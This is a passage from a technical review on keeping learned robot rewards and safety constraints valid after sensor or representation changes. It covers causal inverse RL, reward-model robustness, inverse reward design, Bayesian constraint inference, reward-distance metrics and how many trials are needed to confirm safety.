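where φ is a vector of learned features, the first average is over the group's trajectories and the second is over the trajectories that the learned reward predicts. The penalty steers the network towards features for which a single reward explains all the groups.

Recordings from both warehouses would help such a method tell whether experts avoid signs or wet floors, because experts walk past signs into dry aisles only at the second site. If the constraint were hard and the demonstrations contained no errors, pooling the recordings would be enough, since a single such trip rules out the ban on signs. If both sites put signs in 95 per cent of wet aisles and nowhere else, neither approach would have much evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

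In a grid world, three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner, and one group was much larger than the others. Ordinary IRL overfitted the recorded paths, while the penalised version found a reward that accounted for all three routes.

Ovinnikov and colleagues also learned rewards from ten demonstrations by each of five simulated robots. They then randomly changed the robots' body masses and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The table gives the true reward these policies earned with AIRL as the underlying algorithm. The smoothness penalty is a standard way to reduce overfitting and uses no causal ideas.

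| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

For the hopper and half-cheetah, the smoothness penalty did about as well as the invariance penalty, so not all of the improvement comes from causal invariance. With two other IRL algorithms, the invariance penalty gave the best result on all five robots, though the scores were lower. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength separately for each robot and name this dependence as the method's main limitation. All the robots kept their state variables, so the experiment tested changed dynamics.

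### Causal training for reward models

For text, researchers can intervene by rewriting an answer. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on a few causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance. A language model lists these attributes and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers also pair two answers with a question unrelated to both and train the reward model to score them as a tie. This discourages it from rewarding features such as length or format, without anyone having to list these features in advance.

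The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for one version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. RRM is an earlier method for reducing reliance on irrelevant features.

| Type of item | Standard model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
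| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

On the reworded items of reWordBench, Crome led on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, without having trained on any of them. But its accuracy fell by 19.8 per cent from the original items to the altered ones, compared with 21.5 per cent for RRM, so most of its lead on the altered items already existed on the originals. In some other versions, Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat.

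The method also depends on the language model's list of attributes. If the list omitted an attribute that makes an answer dangerous, the reward model would not learn about it from the rewrites.

### Recent work on constraints

These experiments all concern policies or rewards. Research that infers constraints with an explicit causal model is hard to find, even in 2026. The method of Zhang and colleagues comes fairly close because it considers trajectories the expert could have taken, but it has no causal graph. If the expert rejected a higher-reward trajectory through a wet aisle with a sign in it, the method can't determine whether the expert was avoiding the water or the sign.

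Work in neighbouring fields addresses other parts of the problem. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes causal versions of imitation learning and IRL. In one simulation, the causal IRL method outperformed the expert, but it needed a causal diagram and some knowledge of the form of the reward. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) models changes in the environment as interventions on separate state variables, so an agent can plan while unsure which change has occurred. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that robustness studies have mainly measured reward, leaving largely open whether agents keep to safety constraints.

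### When the variables themselves are in doubt

The main objection to causal methods is that they usually start from a list of causal variables, which a change of representation puts in doubt. A rule about wetness still needs a way to measure wetness through the new camera. If engineers trained a wetness detector on images from the first warehouse, it could learn to detect yellow signs instead of water. *CIVIL* (2025) describes this problem with a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may infer the cup's position from the bowl, so even a policy about the cup can depend on the bowl.

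*Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) directly addresses a change of sensors. In its example, drones film motorway traffic but can't record indicator lights. Suppose a light comes on exactly when the car ahead is about to change lane and the driver behind is about to slow down. In recordings without the light, the car ahead appears to change lane only if the driver behind slows down. A self-driving car that learned this might speed up to try to keep the other car in its lane.

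Their approach treats the sensor as one mechanism among several. If x is the true state, y the recorded reading, a the action and z the outcome, then

P(z, a, y) = Σ P(y | x) P(z, a, x), summed over x.

The left side comes from the recordings, and engineers must know P(y | x), the sensor's characteristics, from physics or tests. With a finite number of states and readings, these are linear equations, with a unique solution if the table P(y | x) is square and invertible. If there are fewer readings than states, as when a detector gives the same reading for people and pillars, several solutions may fit, and the algorithm returns all of them.

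Even when the equations have a unique solution, it gives only frequencies. The warehouse's moisture sensor detects 90 per cent of wet floors, so if it reports 18 wet aisles out of 100, the equations correctly give 20. Two of the 82 aisles that read as dry are therefore wet, but the solution doesn't identify which two. A robot could estimate its average risk correctly and still break a hard constraint.

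*Causal representation learning* tries to find the causal variables in raw data. Richens and Everitt argue that their theorem justifies this aim, since an agent must learn a causal model to be robust to many changes. But passively recorded data often isn't enough to identify the variables. For example, if two hidden variables are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, every rotation of the pair has the same distribution, so no amount of such data can identify the original pair.

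Interventions can remove the ambiguity. In 2023, Chandler Squires and colleagues studied hidden variables that affect one another linearly and that sensors record as linear mixtures. They proved that data from one intervention on each hidden variable are enough to identify the model, and that different models can fit the data if any variable lacks an intervention. Also in 2023, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that two distinct interventions on each variable are enough for nonlinear sensors, under further conditions. One condition is that the readings determine the hidden variables, so the result does not apply when a sensor gives the same reading for different states. The result also does not fix the scale of each variable, so a rule such as "stay 1 metre away" would need a new threshold.

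In the warehouse, engineers could wet some floors and move some signs at random while the new camera records, but intervening on people and collisions is much less feasible. The expert's recordings do not contain such interventions. Natural latents do not require interventions, but their guarantee covers only passive predictions.

*Causal abstraction* is the study of when a coarser description still supports causal conclusions. Under a widely used condition that Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave in 2017, intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as simplifying first and then intervening in the coarse model. Suppose a new sensor reports both water and oil as "wet", and a robot skids on 10 per cent of watery floors and 60 per cent of oily ones. The effect of the intervention do(wet = yes) then depends on the share of wet floors that are oily.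 The risk of a skid is 15 per cent if a tenth of them are oily and 35 per cent if half are.

A hard ban on all wet floors would still work after this merger, because the robot must avoid both liquids anyway. A rule that permits crossings with a risk of up to 20 per cent would fail, because a robot relying on the first figure would cross floors where the risk is 35 per cent. Like the reward-based tests for merging states, the condition can also allow a merger that makes a ban impossible to state. This could happen if two aisles respond identically to every intervention in the model but only one holds recalled goods.

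## How can a failed transfer be detected before it does harm?

An engineer who installs a new sensor can seldom prove that the old constraint still forbids the right situations. A violation would reveal the error, but too late to prevent harm. The robot can give an earlier warning if it keeps track of what its training left undecided, or people can find the error by checking the constraint on examples before the robot relies on it.

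### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to drive to a target over dirt and grass. Her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered. If it follows her reward literally, it may drive straight into it.

Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wanted in the places she had in mind. The reward for a trajectory ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts the squares of each terrain along the way and w holds a weight for each terrain. Alice writes the weights w̃ for a training world M̃, and the model assumes she tends to write weights that produce good behaviour there. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that w are the weights she really wanted:

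P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) P(w) / Z̃(w).

Here φ̃ is the average terrain count when the robot follows w̃ in the training world, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and β describes how good a designer Alice is. Z̃(w) sums exp(β w·φ̃′) over all the rewards she could have written, where φ̃′ is the average terrain count each would have produced.

The training world has no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever Alice writes. The weight on lava drops out of both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z̃(w), and the robot knows as little about it after training as before. It therefore draws a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from this distribution and picks the trajectory that maximises

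Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ),

which assumes the worst sampled weights at every step. Some samples penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grids with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava afterwards. In one version, two sensors gave the same reading for every training square, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. In harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, none of them designed to indicate lava. The cautious robot still avoided lava much better than a literal one when Alice's reward used those numbers directly. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it had no category for lava and labelled some of it as target, which hid the novelty that the robot needed to detect.

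This caution also makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. If 5 per cent of squares are unfamiliar and scattered at random, a 20-square route has about a 36 per cent chance of avoiding them all, so the robot can usually find a way through. At 30 per cent, only about one such route in 1,250 avoids them all. A sensor upgrade that splits every old category could make nearly everything unfamiliar, and the robot might not move at all.

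Recoding the features can also change which action a worst-case planner chooses. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions, and engineers move the zero of each scale so that the second action's features are all zero. The second action is then worth exactly 0 under every sampled reward. The first action's worst case is below 0 unless it is at least as good as the second under every sampled reward, so the robot nearly always picks the second. Setting the first action's features to zero instead would reverse the choice. Neither shift would affect a robot that maximises average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure reward relative to a reference point. The average terrain counts from training worked best, possibly because their test maps resembled the training maps.

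Asking a person can reduce the caution. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, groups the environments a robot meets into batches. For each environment, a person chooses which of several candidate rewards leads to the best behaviour, and the answers are used to update the distribution over rewards before the next batch. The robot plans cautiously throughout. Liampas reports that it adapts quickly to features that first appear after deployment. The environments are grids in which every square comes with a list of its features, so the method can learn the value of a new feature but cannot detect that a sensor has failed to record one.

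### A range of possible constraints

Most ICRL algorithms return a single constraint with no indication of how sure they are. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution instead. As Liu and colleagues set it out, a candidate C marks each state as forbidden or permitted, λ is the penalty for breaking it, and

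p(C, λ | demonstrations) ∝ p(demonstrations | C, λ) p(C, λ).

Even 49 squares allow about 560 trillion candidates, so the algorithm samples them.

In the warehouse with five aisles, the expert used E ten times out of ten, while an unconstrained robot would often have used A or B but hardly ever C. If each aisle starts with an even chance of being forbidden, these ten trips make the bans on A and B almost certain but raise the probability that C is forbidden only to 63 per cent. An engineer can therefore see that C is the aisle to ask about. After 100 trips through E, the probability for C would be 99.6 per cent. However, the starting probabilities depend on the description. If all narrow aisles had to be forbidden or permitted together, ten trips would make the ban on C almost certain too, because A, B and C are all narrow.

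*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to continuous states by training a network to approximate the distribution. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Subramanian, Liu and colleagues let the user choose a confidence level. Their algorithm aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It describes a trajectory's permissibility by a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of evidence for and against, and uses a low quantile, so the constraint loosens as evidence accumulates. At 90 per cent confidence, nine similar safe demonstrations and no evidence against would give a permissibility of 0.79, while 99 demonstrations would give 0.98.

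In tests on five simulated robots at 70 per cent confidence, violations during training fell below 30 per cent on all but the pendulum task, where every method failed. This is encouraging but doesn't test the guarantee directly, because confidence that a constraint is strict enough differs from the share of runs that break it. On a walking robot, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 per cent reduced both violations and reward. If the reward is too low at the required confidence, the user knows to collect more demonstrations. Subramanian and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees zero violations. Zhang and colleagues add that such methods still need a robot to gather data as it learns, which is risky.

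None of this uncertainty reflects features that the description leaves out. The old sensor reported both people and boxes as "obstacle", and the recordings contained 70 safe approaches to obstacles, all of them boxes. By the calculation above, the permissibility of approaching an obstacle is 0.97, and with 700 such approaches it would exceed 0.99. More data therefore increases confidence in a rule that lets the robot drive up to people. Every candidate constraint in the distribution treats people and boxes the same way, so comparing the candidates can't reveal the error.

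An expert who sees more than the robot also never demonstrates how to find out what the robot can't see. For example, a driver who recognises a person at once has no reason to wait and see whether the shape moves. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) infers a distribution over rewards from the expert's demonstrations and an assumed penalty for exploratory behaviour that the expert didn't show. It then computes the best policy under that distribution, which can include gathering information. This could help a robot only if its readings distinguish people from boxes over time.

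Other recent checks concern the dynamics. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues infer a distribution over transition probabilities from near-optimal decisions, including treatment decisions in intensive care. Zhang and colleagues analyse how errors in a learned dynamics model affect the recovered constraint. Checks on the dynamics would not detect that a new camera makes two kinds of object indistinguishable.

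### Distances between reward functions

If engineers have two rewards, such as an old one and one learned again after an upgrade, they can compare them without training a robot on either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC. It first removes any potential shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form,

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

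where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, without regard to the dynamics. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

The robot with two buttons is a small test case if we treat its shaped reward as the learned reward. With γ = 0.9 and all places and buttons equally likely, the standard forms are as follows.

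| Place and button | Learned reward | True reward, old wiring | True reward, new wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle, 1 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Aisle, 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Dock, 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Dock, 2 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |

The correlation is 1 and the distance is 0 over the old robot's transitions, but the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1 over the new robot's. An equal mixture of the two sets of transitions gives a distance of 0.71. An engineer who used only the old robot's transitions would approve a reward that keeps the new robot in the aisle forever.

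Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit this weakness. It matched the true reward in a maze except near one rarely visited spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's transitions and 0.017 on random ones, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which included transitions that reached the spot. A policy trained on this reward scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

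When the chosen transitions do cover what the robot will do, EPIC limits the regret from optimising the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ).

D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is the largest ratio of how often either reward's best policy uses a transition to how often the chosen set contains it. The limit holds under any dynamics that meet this condition, but it can be very loose. With 49 squares, four actions and equal coverage of all transitions, K can be as high as 9,604. At that K, if γ is 0.9 and ‖R‖ is 1, the right-hand side is about 1.5 million times D.

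Two later proposals take the dynamics into account. In 2022, Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD, a distance that averages over transitions that can really happen. In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) point out that DARD gives no guaranteed limit on regret. They propose a family of distances that also ignores differences in how two reward functions reward next states, if those differences average out under the given dynamics.

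| Distance | Uses the dynamics | What its size bounds |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No | Regret from above, for the best policies, if coverage is adequate |
| DARD | Yes | Nothing proved |
| STARC | Yes | Worst-case regret from above and below, in one environment |

The lower bound means that when the STARC distance is large, some policy change that looks like an improvement under the learned reward must cause a large loss under the true one. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems, the correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. In continuous problems, sampling can distort the estimated distances. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards and 1.71 between two opposite ones, so they trust the ranking of the distances more than their exact values. *Reward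 Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses data that lack many of the possible transitions.

These distances suit rewards better than hard constraints. Even at a distance of zero, the learned reward may contain shaping that would ban safe actions if the reward were used as a constraint.

All three distances also assume that both rewards use the same states and actions. The correlation pairs the value of a transition under one reward with the value of the same transition under the other, so to compare rewards over different state spaces, engineers must first decide which transitions are the same. This is simple when the new description refines the old one, but when states are merged, engineers must choose how to weight them in an average. A wrong mapping can give a wrong distance. For example, if somebody confused the aisle with the dock, the EPIC distance between the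 button robot's true reward and itself would be 1 instead of 0.

### Labelling the same situations twice

Engineers can check the transfer more directly, without a reward distance or a complete mapping, by running the old and new sensors side by side on a small set of situations. A person marks each situation as forbidden or permitted. The person should judge harm, such as contact with a worker, because a judgement about when to brake would depend on how well the old robot brakes. The engineers then apply the old rule to the old readings and the transferred rule to the new ones, and the pattern of disagreements with the person's labels suggests what caused the errors.

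| Person's label | Old rule | Transferred rule | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Forbids | Permits | The transfer lost part of the constraint |
| Forbidden | Permits | Permits | The original inference missed it |
| Permitted | Permits | Forbids | The transfer made the rule too strict |
| Permitted | Forbids | Forbids | The original rule was over-conservative |

If two situations have the same new reading but different labels, the translation condition fails, and the engineers need another sensor or a longer record of readings. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) applied a similar idea, a measure of overlap, to two learned descriptions of one maze.

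The robot can stay parked during this test because the engineers only need its readings, so they can stage dangerous situations with a mannequin instead of waiting for real ones. Suppose they label 200 situations, 60 of them forbidden, and the transferred rule catches all 60 but also blocks 21 of the 140 permitted ones. The rate of needless prohibitions is 15 per cent. The rate of missed violations could still be almost 5 per cent, because a rule that misses one forbidden situation in 20 would catch 60 in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

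Some questions can't be answered from the old recordings. If the new sensor divides "obstacle" into "person", "box" and "trolley", somebody has to say which of them the robot may approach. Three such questions are manageable, but ten new yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask about individually. It makes sense to start with combinations that are common at the site and on which the candidate constraints disagree, much as Villin and colleagues chose dynamics that would reveal the most. Some information from the target is probably necessary, since ConTraIRL also failed without target samples.

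### How many safe trials are enough?

Trials with a moving robot come last. If the true chance of a violation is p per trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, engineers need enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
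|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At five minutes each, 2,995 trials take about 250 hours. If the engineers decide in advance to tolerate one violation, they need about 4,740 trials to reach the same conclusion. If they change the rule after a violation, they have to start counting again.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. A hundred runs down one aisle on one afternoon are not independent. Suppose the robot still follows the rule about orange vests, and a visitor without a vest crosses its path on one trip in 1,000. There is about a 61 per cent chance that 500 ordinary trips would include no such visitor.

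Staged trials can replace a far larger number of ordinary trips if engineers know which situations to stage. If the robot passes 299 trials with a mannequin without a vest, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100 such encounters. These encounters happen on one trip in 1,000, so they cause a violation on fewer than one trip in 100,000. Establishing the same limit with ordinary trips would take about 300,000 of them. But somebody first has to realise that vests matter, and there may be no sign of this in the old recordings or the robot's own uncertainty.
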